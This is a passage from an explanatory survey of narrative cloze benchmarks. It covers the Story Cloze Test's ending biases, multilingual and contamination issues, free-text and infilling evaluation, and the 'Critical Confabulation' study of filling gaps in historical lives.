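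When they left out the first stage, in which the model practises writing missing events, accuracy fell from 62.94% to 61.08%. When they left out the second, which trains it on the multiple-choice format, accuracy fell to 40.00%, so this stage added almost 23 points. Some of this gain may come from a better grasp of which events go together, and some from learning what random distractors look like, such as verbs with objects that do not suit them. Running the trained model on the candidates without the context would show how much it relies on such clues, but none of their comparisons does this.

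### When the sentence contains the answer

*Integrating Deep Event-Level and Script-Level Information for Script Event Prediction* (2021) introduced MCPredictor, a program that follows several participants at once and uses the text the events came from as well as the events themselves. Zhu and colleagues reproduced it on a larger set of items built with the 2016 procedure, where it reached 67.14% accuracy. When they replaced the original sentences in the test with similar ones retrieved from the training articles, accuracy fell to 50.27%. Their own model scored 67.21% on the same items without any of the original text.

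In *Narrative Embedding*, Wilner, Woolridge and Glick (2021) reported the highest accuracy, 92.13%, more than 40 points above Granroth-Wilding and Clark's result. They kept the earlier design but took the word vectors from BERT, a pretrained model in which a word's vector depends on the whole sentence around it.

Leaked answers probably account for much of this result. In "Police arrested him and charged him with fraud", BERT's vector for "arrested" already reflects the word "charged", so the context contains a trace of the charge even when the tester hides it. Wilner and colleagues argued against this explanation on the grounds that a leak should help a version using every word of the event more than one using only the verb. The two versions scored 92.13% and 92.22%. But the verb's vector already reflects the rest of the sentence, so both versions could leak equally. Wilner and colleagues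 suggest that future studies hide the answer's words before computing the vectors. Until somebody does that, the score is not comparable with the others.

### Comparing probabilities or asking for a letter

A tester can have a language model assign a probability to each candidate and take the most probable one as its answer, or can label the candidates A to E and ask the model for a letter.

The probability method has to deal with length, because every extra word lowers the probability of a text. Zhu and colleagues add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities of each word or word piece, so a lower total means a more probable text. In their example, a story about a city planning how to spend a budget surplus, the candidate "city spoken" has a total of 30.0 and the correct answer, "city channeling program", has 34.1, so adding selects the shorter, wrong candidate. Dividing by the number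 of pieces, counting the full stop and an end marker, gives 30.0 / 4 = 7.5 and 34.1 / 6 = 5.7, so averaging selects the correct answer. Across the whole test, averaging scored 62.94% and adding scored 60.84%.

Averaging introduces a smaller distortion of its own. The model splits "channeling" into "channel" and "ing", and the second piece costs little once the first is in place, which lowers the average. Common phrases also keep an advantage under either method. One could correct for this by subtracting the candidate's log probability without the context:

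log P(c | context) − log P(c)

This is the PMI between the candidate and the context, the same quantity that Chambers and Jurafsky used to keep "said" from winning.

Asking for a letter avoids the length problem and lets the model compare the candidates directly. It also makes the score depend on how well the model follows the format. In another of Tao and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT concluded after reasoning that neither of two options was right, although one was. When ChatGPT wrote out its reasoning, the researchers had to use it a second time to identify the option it had chosen. A model may also prefer certain letters regardless of the candidates' content.

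In 2023, Tao and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored 32.7% on MCNC with no examples and 40.5% with eight worked examples. Asking it to think step by step lowered the score to 24.4%, not far above chance. BLOOMZ, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 38.5%. BLOOM and Flan-T5 both scored 21.6%, possibly because both models mostly gave the same letter. A fine-tuned model had reached 64.6% by then. ChatGPT scored about 90% when choosing between two story endings, and the researchers attributed the difference to the fuller wording of the stories. This is plausible, since a model trained on ordinary prose can infer little from a phrase like "Canada be ok".

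These scores come from models several generations older than those of 2026, and comparable MCNC scores for the newer models are hard to find. Cheng and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their own MCNC results because most items were too long for it. The scores also cannot be used to tell which way of scoring is better. BART reached 40.0% when scored by probability, before it was trained on choices, and ChatGPT reached 40.5% by choosing among listed options with eight examples, but the two models differ in too many other respects. A fair comparison would score one model both ways on the same items.

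Researchers still build specialised models for the task, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did in *Semantic and Sentiment Dual-Enhanced Generative Model for Script Event Prediction*. Others have replaced the event chains with longer texts. In *DocScript* (2024), Mathur, Morariu and colleagues tested systems on choosing the next event in long documents, and ChatGPT and Flan-T5 performed poorly.

*From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026) gives a model two to five dated news documents in order and asks which of four or five events occurs in the next document. The researchers add irrelevant documents on the same topic, so that matching the topic is not enough to find the answer. They also paraphrase the correct event and remove its specific details, so that a model cannot find it by looking for repeated words. But unless the wrong options are equally vague, a model could learn to pick the option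 with the fewest details.

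## Choosing the ending of a short story

Software generates the questions for the multiple-choice narrative cloze, and the software's mistakes end up in them. In the Story Cloze Test, which Mostafazadeh and colleagues published in 2016, people write both the stories and the endings. One person writes a five-sentence story about everyday life, and another writes two new last sentences for it, one that fits and one that doesn't. The system reads the first four sentences and chooses between the two endings. Random guessing scores 50%.

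### From news verbs to everyday stories

The researchers, who included Chambers, thought that programs trained on news learned little about ordinary life. Like Granroth-Wilding and Clark, they also thought that a verb and a role gave too little detail about an event. Personal blogs describe daily life, but they ramble, and picking out the events would have been a separate research problem. So the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write stories.

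The stories had five sentences of at most 70 characters each, with a beginning, an ending and something happening in between. Workers could choose any subject, because that had given the best results in pilot studies. They also had to make the stories realistic. The instructions gave a story in which a kitten beats a puppy at basketball by 40 points as a bad example, and the same story about two people called Bill and Sam as a good one.

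The resulting corpus, ROCStories, had 49,255 stories by 932 workers in 2016 and later grew to about 98,000. Its most common events, "go" and "get", each make up less than 2% of the total, so no verb dominates the way "said" does in news chains.

To test whether the stories are coherent, the researchers shuffled the sentences of 50 random stories and asked five workers to put each story back in order. The workers restored the exact order in 82.4% of attempts. Convention helped them, because stories tend to introduce the characters first and end with a conclusion, but the workers also placed each middle sentence correctly at least 86% of the time.

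Few of these stories follow a script in Schank's sense. Something has to happen in them. In one of the model stories shown to the workers, a hurricane washes away a family's beach house. To predict that the family will miss the house, a reader needs to know how people feel about losing things, which is more general knowledge than the steps of a restaurant meal.

### Writing and checking the endings

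For each of 13,500 stories, the researchers removed the last sentence and asked a worker to write a right ending and a wrong ending. Both had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone. Without the second rule, a system could have rejected absurd endings by reading only the endings. Here is one item, with its context shortened.

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Jim gets a credit card at college. |
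| Sentence 2 | He has no job, so he pays for everything with it. |
| Sentence 3 | By the time he graduates he owes $10,000. |
| Sentence 4 | He sees that he was foolish to spend so much. |
| Right ending | "Jim decided to devise a plan for repayment." |
| Wrong ending | "Jim decided to open another credit card." |

Opening another credit card is an ordinary thing to do. It is the wrong ending here only because Jim has just regretted his spending, and even so, plenty of people in his position have done it. The right ending is the more sensible of the two, but either could have happened.

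The researchers then checked the items by turning each into two complete stories and having three workers rate each story on a three-point scale. They kept an item only if all three gave the top rating to the story with the right ending and the middle rating to the story with the wrong one. This left 3,742 items, or 28%, which they split evenly into a validation set for tuning programs and a test set.

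They report that people score 100% on the test, but this follows from how they chose the items. They kept an item only if it had six matching judgements. If each judgement had matched independently with the same probability p, keeping 28% of the items would mean p⁶ = 0.28, so p would be about 0.81. Some of the discarded items were probably badly written, but people would almost certainly have scored below 100% on all 13,500.

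### The first scores and the 2017 contest

None of the programs that the researchers tried came close to the human score. The table gives accuracy on the 1,871 test items.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Event chains with PMI, learned from news | 47.8% |
| Ending whose mood matches the whole story | 49.2% |
| Event chains with PMI, learned from ROCStories | 49.4% |
| Always the first ending | 51.3% |
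| Ending with the closest average word vector | 53.9% |
| Ending with the closest sentence vector | 55.2% |
| Deep Structured Semantic Model | 58.5% |
| People | 100% |

The Deep Structured Semantic Model uses two neural networks, one to turn the context into a vector and one to do the same for the ending. It learns to give a story and its true ending similar vectors, then picks the ending whose vector is closer to the story's. With this many items, the sampling error near 50% is about 1.2 points, so only the three vector methods clearly beat guessing. Within a year, other researchers disproved Mostafazadeh and colleagues' conclusion that a program that did well on their test would be "demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding".

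A 2017 workshop in Valencia held a contest on the same items. *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, 2017) describes the eight entries.

| Team | Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | writing style of the endings, plus a language model | 75.2% |
| University of Illinois | sequence of events, course of emotions, consistency of topic | 74.4% |
| Heidelberg University | neural network on pretrained word vectors | 72.8% |
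| Technical University of Darmstadt | neural network plus features such as sentiment and negation | 71.7% |
| Goethe University Frankfurt | classifier on pretrained word vectors | 70.0% |
| University of Southern California | neural network trained on invented wrong endings | 67.2% |
| Educational Testing Service | rules based on sentiment, then on word association | 62.1% |
| IIT Varanasi | overlap in sentiment and similarity of sentences | 60.4% |

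The contestants' 98,159 training stories all had good endings, so a program had no bad endings to learn from. In *An RNN-based Binary Classifier for the Story Cloze Test*, the Southern California team of Roemmele, Kobayashi and colleagues (2017) created bad endings in four ways. Training on endings taken at random from other stories gave at best 63.2% accuracy, endings from similar stories 62.1%, sentences repeated from earlier in the same story 56.0%, and endings written by a language model 54.4%. A mixture of all four reached 67.2%. The team inferred from the success of the random endings that in many items the right ending is simply the one closer in meaning to the story.

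Other researchers ignored the training stories and trained on the 1,871 validation items, which do have wrong endings written by people. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl, 2018), a network that read the whole story scored 62.6% after training on ROCStories with random wrong endings, and 71.6% after training on the validation items. The same change raised the score of a network that read only the ending from 60.8% to 72.6%. The networks therefore learned from the validation items mostly how to recognise a bad ending without using the story.

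### Picking the right ending without the story

The winning team had already investigated the reason in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017), which compared the original last sentences of stories with the right and wrong endings that workers wrote later. Original endings averaged 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47. Wrong endings more often began with a name and contained words such as "hates". Right endings had more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and".

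Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, later found more negation in the wrong endings too. For example, in two of the contest organisers' stories, when Gina loses her phone, the wrong ending is that she no longer wants it, and when Sammy's coffee grinder breaks, the wrong ending is that he doesn't much like coffee. "Pizza" was also common in wrong endings. Sharma and colleagues suspect that workers who needed a wrong object often used the first one they thought of.

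Schwartz and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence from features of a sentence, on the validation endings. The features were the sentence's length, its runs of one to five words and its runs of four characters. In the runs of words, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech so that the classifier would learn sentence patterns more than topics. It labelled 64.5% of individual test endings correctly.

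The Story Cloze Test is easier than judging single endings because exactly one of the two endings is known to be right. When the classifier gave both the same label, the researchers reversed the label with the lower confidence. This raised its accuracy to 72.4%, better than five of the eight contest entries, although it used only the endings and not the stories. Such a gain is expected, because if the scores of right and wrong endings followed two bell curves of equal width, 64.5% on single endings would correspond to about 70% on pairs.

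They also trained a language model on ROCStories to make use of the story itself. Choosing the ending with the higher probability given the story scored only 55%. Dividing that probability by the probability of the ending on its own, the same correction as in PMI, raised the score to 67.7%. Combining the language model's probabilities with the style features gave 75.2%, which won the contest.

Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel reached a similar result in 2017. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the system by Cai and colleagues as a neural network that encodes the words of each sentence and then the sentences of the story, using attention to give more weight to the more useful parts. It scored 74.7% when given the story and 72.5% when given only the endings. Cai and colleagues also found that a person who saw only the endings could pick the right one 78% of the time.

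The human result suggests that some of the accuracy without the story comes from knowledge of the world, not just from style. A person is unlikely to notice that wrong endings start with a name slightly more often, but can easily see that people find lost phones more often than they stop wanting them. Right endings also tend to be more cheerful. Three contest teams reached 60% to 65% accuracy with sentiment alone, and a sentiment program that Sharma and colleagues used gave right endings an average score of 0.146 and wrong ones 0.011.

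Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried to prevent a style bias by having the same worker write both endings. This removed differences between writers, but one person still writes differently when writing a wrong ending. Schwartz and colleagues also tried their classifier on COPA, an older test of cause and effect whose writers were told to be brief and to avoid names and slang. It scored 53.2%, close to guessing, though COPA has only 1,000 items, so the classifier also had less to learn from.

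Later systems scored higher without making much more use of the story. Srinivasan and colleagues' network reached 76.5% accuracy when given only the ending and the sentence before it, compared with 71.6% when given the full story. The comparison slightly disadvantages the full-story version, because they trained it once and averaged the others over five runs, and because it had more to learn from the same few items. Even so, the version with one sentence of context came within about a point of the best published score at the time.

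Liu, Cohn and Baldwin (2018), in *Narrative Modeling with Memory Chains and Semantic Supervision*, reached 78.5% accuracy with a network that kept separate memories for events, sentiment and topic. During training, they guided each memory by marking the words relevant to it. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without the guidance on sentiment but was 78.7% without the guidance on events. Marking the events therefore brought no measurable benefit, although the test was supposed to be about events. Liu and colleagues blamed errors in the software that labelled them.

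### The rebuilt test

Sharma and colleagues tried to fix the test. They first built their own classifier for endings, which used length, sentiment, sentence complexity and short sequences of words and characters, and scored 71.5% on the original items. They then collected 5,000 new stories and compared two ways of obtaining wrong endings.

One way of writing the endings kept the original procedure but required the two endings to stay on the story's subject, differ by no more than two words in length and, where possible, have a similar tone. The other way kept the story's own last sentence as the right ending and asked a second worker to alter it until the story no longer made sense. The worker could change the length by at most three words and could not simply insert "not". The endings-only classifier scored 70.9% on endings from the first procedure and 69.5% on those from the second, so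 the researchers chose the second. After a new check by three raters, 1,571 items remained for validation and 1,571 for testing.

| System | Original test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois system (events, emotions, topic), improved version | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Endings-only classifier | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Ending with the closest average word vector | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

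The Illinois system lost almost 17 points and fell below a classifier that ignores the story. Its features were supposed to capture the course of events, but they included the endings, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the system had mostly learned the bias. The revision removed only part of that bias, since the endings-only classifier still beat guessing by more than 14 points.

The new design may also have introduced its own bias, because the story's author now writes the right ending and somebody else writes the wrong one. Schwartz and colleagues had found this pair the easiest to tell apart, with 75.6% accuracy on single endings. The difference should be smaller when the second writer starts from the original sentence, but it could still explain why the word-vector method improved, since a writer tends to reuse words. Sharma and colleagues asked researchers to report scores on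 both versions and proposed that future contests keep the test items secret.

### Pretrained models and other languages

Pretraining helped on this test even before modern language models. Srinivasan and colleagues reached 76.5% with a sentence encoder pretrained on a large collection of books, but only 63.0% when the network had to learn its sentence vectors from the task. By 2023, ChatGPT was choosing the right ending about 90% of the time in tests by Tao and colleagues.

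A tester can evaluate a large language model without training it on any items, by comparing the probabilities it gives the two endings. The model then cannot learn the workers' habits from the validation set, so the style bias matters less. It may still give a cheerful or commonplace ending the higher probability, whatever the story is.

Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues at Meta (2021) extended this form of the test to other languages in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*. They had professional translators put the 2016 validation items into ten languages, including Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Basque. The resulting test, XStoryCloze, has 1,511 test items in each language. Because the translators worked from the original version, the wrong endings presumably keep their negations and gloomier mood. Lin and colleagues warn that translation leaves traces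 in a test that can inflate measures of how well a skill carries over between languages. Their largest model, XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters, averaged 65.4% with no examples and 66.5% with four.

The next table combines scores for a smaller XGLM from *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) with scores for two newer models from *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Liu, Joshi and colleagues measured the newer models' scores as a baseline before removing narrative representations from the models.

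| Model | English | Russian | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 1.7 billion parameters | 63.1% | 60.0% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 82.7% | 74.7% | 73.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 85.0% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 68.0% |

The test still separates small models of different generations, and it clearly shows how much weaker they are in Hindi than in English. It is less reliable for small differences because each score has a sampling error of about one point. The 1.5-point gap between Gemma and Llama in Russian, for example, could be chance.

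Much of the test's use in 2026 is with small or specialised models. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) uses XStoryCloze to compare multilingual models, but takes some rival models' scores from earlier papers, so differences in scoring method may affect the comparison. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper on models that learn from speech, uses a spoken version. One variant tests mainly whether an ending suits the story's topic. In preliminary experiments with only one wrong ending per story, scores on this variant differed a good deal between copies of the same model trained from different random starting points.

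The strongest models score close to the maximum, which leaves little room to tell them apart. If two models each score about 90% on 1,871 items, they have to differ by about two points for the difference to be statistically significant. An accuracy of 90% is also less impressive because a classifier can reach 72% on the original items without reading the stories.

### Have models already seen the items?

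Researchers have been able to download the Story Cloze Test since 2016, so some of its items have probably ended up in training data. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a language model trained on over 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), looked for runs of words that test items shared with the training text. It found at least one for each of the 1,871 validation items in the Story Cloze Test, but for only 6 of 1,767 items in WinoGrande, another commonsense test. A shared run of words is still weak evidence of a leak, because stories about everyday life are full of ordinary phrases. It does not show that the training text contained a whole story or indicated which ending was right.

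The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, by Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), lists the Story Cloze Test among the contaminated tests for FLAN, a Google model trained to follow instructions. They count any overlap above 0% as contamination and caution that the reports they collected used different methods and are hard to compare.

XStoryCloze has the same problem, because its English items come from the validation set that the GLaM researchers flagged. Google and Meta have not released the training text of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, so outsiders cannot repeat the check for those models. If that text included the English items, it would raise the models' English scores more than their Hindi ones and explain some of the gap of 17 to 19 points, though weaker Hindi is the simpler explanation. A tester could check by writing a few hundred new English stories and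 endings and comparing the models' scores on them with those on the old items.

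## Writing the missing event as free text

Items in the multiple-choice narrative cloze and the Story Cloze Test include the right answer, so the system only has to recognise it. The original ranking test also used a fixed list of about 9,000 events, which nearly always included the hidden one. In an open-ended narrative cloze, the system writes the missing event itself, without a list, and the tester compares the result with the reference answer, which is the event from the source text.

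A system that writes the missing event itself can no longer score points by spotting odd distractors or gloomy endings, as the endings-only classifiers did on the Story Cloze Test. However, its answers are much harder to mark.

### Four answers to one blank

Here is an invented story with one event missing: "Lena missed the last train. She rang her brother. ___ The next day she thanked him for getting her home." The table shows how each format treats four possible answers.

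| Answer | Ranking | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer: "Her brother drove her home." | the score is the position of (drove, object) | right | right |
| Paraphrase: "He brought her back by car." | (brought, object) counts as a wrong event | the tester must leave it out | right to a reader, wrong by exact matching |
| Different event that fits: "He paid for a taxi." | has no place in Lena's chain | the tester must leave it out | acceptable to a reader, but not what happened |
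| Contradiction: "Her brother left her stranded." | (left, object) counts as a wrong event | a good distractor | wrong to any reader |

Ranking penalizes the paraphrase and the contradiction equally. A program that ranks both above (drove, object) loses one place for each, although the paraphrase is practically right and the contradiction is impossible. The taxi payment cannot appear in the ranking, because the chain includes only events that involve Lena, and she takes no part in the payment.

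In a multiple-choice item, the tester settles these questions in advance. An item that offered all four answers would have three defensible ones, so a careful tester would drop the paraphrase and the taxi. With free text, the tester has to decide after the system has answered, and simple scoring rules go wrong. The contradiction shares three of its five words with the reference answer (her, brother, her), while the paraphrase shares one of its six and the taxi sentence shares none. A score based on shared words would therefore rank the contradiction, the only impossible answer, above both the paraphrase and the taxi sentence.

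The number of possible answers is also much larger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five words. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to rule out one at a time. In a multiple-choice item with five options, a system can earn the point by rejecting four. With free text, rejecting the idea that Lena's brother abandoned her still leaves the lift, the taxi, a friend with a van and many other possibilities.

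Without candidates to choose from, the system must also decide how much detail to give. "He helped her" is almost certainly true but barely names an event. "He drove her forty miles through the rain in his slippers" gives the right event but adds three details that the story does not support. It is not obvious which answer should score higher.

### Predicting the next sentence

Pichotta and Mooney introduced free text to the narrative cloze in 2016, in the experiment that compared a network trained on events with one trained on plain sentences. They redefined the task as predicting text, in this case the sentence that follows a given one.

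Pichotta and Mooney's system has two recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, updating a vector after each word. The first, the encoder, turns a sentence into a vector of 500 numbers. The second, the decoder, starts from that vector and generates the next sentence word by word until it produces an end marker. They compare this to translating a sentence into its successor. They trained the networks on English Wikipedia and tested them on 10,000 sentences from other articles. The vocabulary held the 50,000 most frequent words, and a placeholder replaced all others, including many names.

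The event version uses only each sentence's verbs and their participants. It predicts the events of the next sentence, and another network then turns those events into English.

To score the sentences, Pichotta and Mooney used BLEU, a measure of word overlap that Papineni and colleagues devised in 2002 for machine translation. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the output that also occur in the reference. A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in the reference. Then

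BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and shrinks as the output gets shorter, so that a system cannot do well by writing two or three safe words. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

For "Her brother left her stranded", p₁ is 3/5 and p₂ is 1/4, since the only matching word pair is "her brother". No three-word sequence matches, so p₃ and the BLEU score are both 0. Most short sentences score 0 for this reason, so testers usually add up the counts over the whole test set before they calculate the shares.

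| System | BLEU | BLEU without brevity penalty | Single words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the input sentence | 1.88 | 1.88 | 22.6% |
| Events to events to text | 0.34 | 0.66 | 19.9% |
| Text to text | 5.20 | 7.84 | 30.9% |

The text network did best, and the event version did worse than repeating the input. Pichotta and Mooney suggest that reducing a sentence to events discards too much information for a network to reproduce the wording. BLEU measures matches in exact wording, so it was likely to favour the text network.

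Even the best score is very low compared with typical scores in translation, where the input determines most of the output. Pichotta and Mooney attribute this partly to writers leaving out what is easy to predict. Giving the network five preceding sentences instead of one raised BLEU from 5.80 to 6.83 but lowered the share of single words matched from 29.4% to 21.4%.

The two networks were almost equal at recovering the next event exactly. With partial credit for each correct component, the text network scored 30.3% and the event network 26.7%. The paper's text reverses these two results, but its table is clear. A baseline that always guessed the most common event in the training data scored 26.5%, so on this measure the event network gained almost nothing from reading the previous sentence.

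Some of the network's sentences are better than their scores indicate. One input reports that a man called White died two days after Curly Bill shot him, and the network continued that he was buried in a cemetery. The article instead says that White had testified, before dying, that he thought the pistol went off by accident. Burial is a sensible guess, and nobody could have predicted the testimony from the input. Another input says that a foundation stone was laid in 1867, and the network continued that something was founded in the early 20th century, which is hard to reconcile with the date. Yet this sentence shares the word "the" with its reference twice, while the burial sentence shares at most the word "he" with its own.

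Pichotta and Mooney chose BLEU as a natural equivalent, for text, of checking whether a system recovers a hidden event, but they did not consider it obviously the best measure. They also reported scores without the brevity penalty, since a short sentence on the right subject may be a good answer, and called for comparisons with human judgments.

### Human ratings of the guesses

In *Learning Statistical Scripts with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pichotta and Mooney (2016) had already collected such judgments for events from the network that builds an event one part at a time. *Advances in Statistical Script Learning* (Pichotta, 2017) gives the ratings in full.

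Workers on Mechanical Turk read 100 short passages and rated how likely each guessed event was, from 1 (very unlikely or irrelevant) to 5 (very likely), with 0 for nonsense. For each passage they saw one guess from each of four programs and one event picked at random from the 10,000 most frequent. Another network had turned the events into English phrases. The researchers excluded the ten most common verbs, such as "have" and "know", because a guess that somebody has something is nearly always true and uninformative.

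Two of the programs recorded the nouns in an event, and the other two recorded only which participants it shared with other events. The last column excludes ratings from workers who gave random events an average rating above 1.

| Program | Recall at 25 | Rating, all workers | Rating, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random event | – | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| Counting, shared participants | 0.124 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
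| Counting, nouns | 0.037 | 2.47 | 2.21 |
| Network, shared participants | 0.152 | 3.03 | 3.08 |
| Network, nouns | 0.061 | 3.31 | 3.67 |

The noun network had the highest rating with or without the filter, and its lead was statistically significant. The unfiltered ratings are more reliable because the filter forces the random events' ratings below 1.

Pichotta and Mooney's short summary of this work puts the recall of 0.152 beside the rating of 3.67. This is misleading because, as the table shows, the two scores belong to different versions of the network. Between the two noun programs, the network scores about two-thirds higher than the counting program on both recall and the filtered rating. The ratings therefore do not show that the cloze undervalued the network relative to the counting program.

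These results show that cloze scores cannot be compared across kinds of event. The noun network had less than half the recall of the network that tracked shared participants, because it also had to supply the nouns, but people preferred the noun network's guesses.

Pichotta later had people rate whole sentences in much the same way, with three ratings for each of 150 test items and 3 meaning neutral. The event version averaged 1.94 and the text network 2.35. The sentence that came next in the article averaged only 3.86. Pichotta suspected that the raters' expectations were somehow biased. Another explanation is that the raters were judging likelihood, and real writers often report things that a reader would not expect. If so, an accurate answer can get a low rating for being surprising.

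### Choosing a continuation and writing one

*Neural Networks for Narrative Continuation* (Roemmele, 2018) studies both choosing the next sentence of a story from a list and writing a new one. Roemmele argues that a system able to write good continuations should also be able to choose one, but that a score on choosing cannot replace a test of writing. Without a list, a story has many acceptable continuations, and which ones are good depends on the purpose. The most obvious next event is ideal in the Story Cloze Test, but a novelist who wants ideas may find it useless.

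In Roemmele's experiment, each program read twenty sentences from a children's novel published between 1850 and 1950 and wrote the twenty-first. The test used 18,000 such passages. One program was a recurrent network trained on 607,627 stories from fiction-writing websites. Another searched those stories for the sentence most similar to the last one in the passage and returned the sentence that followed it. For comparison, Roemmele used random sentences from the collection and strings of random words.

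Roemmele compared the results with the novelists' own sentences on sixteen automatic measures. The network did well on grammar, scoring 0.992 on an automatic checker compared with 0.982 for the novelists. But the novelists did best on all seven measures of how well a sentence fits its story. On average, 64% of the noun phrases in their sentences referred to something already in the passage, compared with 54% for the network and 44% for random sentences.

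Embedding similarity was a less informative measure of fit. The average similarity between the embeddings of the new sentence and the story was 0.799 for the novelists and 0.733 for the network. But strings of random words scored 0.718, above the search program at 0.713 and the random human sentences at 0.682. Tests that accept an answer once its embedding is close enough to the reference answer's could therefore accept incoherent answers.

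Some of the network's sentences were safe guesses because they were so generic. In one passage, a boy wonders whether a woman's predictions will come true. In the novel, someone then asks him whether he thinks his father is really coming home. The network instead wrote that the narrator said "Course" and nodded, which would suit almost any conversation.

Roemmele also had writers judge the sentences indirectly, through a program called Creative Help. A writer could request a next sentence and then edit it, and Roemmele measured how much of the suggestion remained. Writers tended to keep more of a suggestion when its embedding was closer to the story's, but the correlation was only 0.26, and the correlations for the other measures were even weaker.

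### Text on both sides of the gap

Roemmele's programs and the network in Pichotta and Mooney's 2016 experiment both used only the text before the gap. If Lena's story stopped after the phone call, her brother might well leave her stranded. The story's last sentence rules this out, but it fits both the lift and the taxi.

Researchers call the task infilling when the system is given the text both before and after the missing event. *COMPASS* (2022) traces infilling from the Story Cloze Test to programs that write a story's ending, and then to programs that write a missing sentence anywhere in the story. The sentence is harder to write because it must fit the later text, but that text also gives the system more evidence and leaves fewer acceptable answers.

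Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020), in *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, found a simple way to let an ordinary language model use the text on both sides of a gap. They put a marker in each gap and move the missing words to the end. "She ate leftover pasta for lunch" becomes "She ate [blank] for [blank]", followed by "leftover pasta" and "lunch". The model therefore processes all the text around the gaps before it writes the answers.

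Versions of GPT-2, an early large language model, trained on the ROCStories had a perplexity on hidden sentences of 27.1 when given only the text after the gap, 18.3 with only the text before it and 15.6 with both. Perplexity applies to each word or word piece, so over a sentence of ten pieces, the drop from 18.3 to 15.6 makes the original about (18.3 / 15.6)¹⁰, or five times, as probable.

Donahue and colleagues rejected overlap measures such as BLEU because a good answer may share no words with the original, for example "a sandwich" in place of "leftover pasta". Perplexity avoids this problem by scoring the probability of the original sentence, so it does not measure the quality of what the model would write.

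Pichotta's thesis also includes an infilling version. When the text network used context on both sides of the gap instead of only the preceding sentence, its human rating rose from 2.35 to 2.56. BLEU fell slightly, from 3.75 to 3.63, but BLEU without the brevity penalty rose from 4.55 to 6.35. The human ratings support the doubts about the penalty, although four systems are too few to show how well either version of BLEU tracks quality.

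Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) went further in *INSET* and did not require the answer to resemble the missing sentence. They defined a good answer as one that is fluent and meaningful, forms a coherent paragraph with the surrounding sentences, and matches their style. They also tried supplying a few keywords from the missing sentence, which reduces the number of possible answers and can raise BLEU considerably. They still expected keywords to make the task harder, because the system has to work out what the original writer meant instead of writing any sentence that fits.

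### What fluent models left unsolved

Huang and colleagues observed that language models already handled syntax well and that fitting the meaning of the context was subtler. Donahue and colleagues tested how convincing generated sentences were by replacing one sentence in a five-sentence story with a model's and asking people to find it. Random guessing would fail 80% of the time. People failed 45% of the time when the model used the text on both sides of the gap and 41% when it used only the text before the gap. With 100 responses per model, this difference could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that the later text made the sentences more convincing.

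Their model was the smallest version of GPT-2. Much larger models have since made grammar and fluency a minor concern, but the hidden event is still not easy to recover. In *Critical Confabulation* (2025), open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters scored about 28% to 48% on a free-text cloze.

Writing more fluently does not help a system guess an event that the context does not determine, such as White's testimony about the pistol. A stronger model may have been trained on the article, but then it is recalling the event instead of inferring it from the context.

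Fluency has also made marking harder. In 2016, a tester could dismiss many bad answers at sight because they were short, vague or full of placeholders. "Her brother left her stranded" is a grammatical sentence, so a human reader or a judge model has to compare it with the rest of Lena's story to find the fault. The taxi answer fits the rest of the story, so only the original text gives a reason to reject it.

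## A free-text cloze on little-documented lives

Historians may know a few dated facts about a person and nothing about the years between. *Critical Confabulation*, a November 2025 paper by Peiqi Sui of McGill University and colleagues, uses the open-ended narrative cloze to test whether a language model can suggest events that might fill such gaps. The researchers took the lives of 156 little-known people from an archive of Black writing, hid one event at a time, and asked models to write the missing event. On the best run, the model's answer was close enough to the hidden event to count as a match 59.7% of the time. Most models never reached 50%. The team presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

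### Critical fabulation

Developers usually treat hallucinations, plausible but false statements by a model, as defects. In *Confabulation* (2024), Sui and other co-authors argued that some hallucinations are valuable because models fill gaps with consistent stories, much as human storytellers do. The 2025 paper applies this idea to history. Its title adapts "critical fabulation", a term from Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American literature and history.

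Hartman (2008), in *Venus in Two Acts*, writes about two girls who died on the slave ship Recovery. In 1792 a court tried the captain, John Kimber, for murdering them and acquitted him. The trial left almost no information about one of the girls except that the crew called her Venus and that she had the pox. Hartman considered writing a scene in which the girls were friends and one comforted the other as she died, but decided against it because it would have consoled the writer and misrepresented the violence on the ship. Hartman defines critical fabulation as rearranging the known elements of a story, retelling it from contested points of view, and imagining what might have happened, without claiming to recover the lives described.

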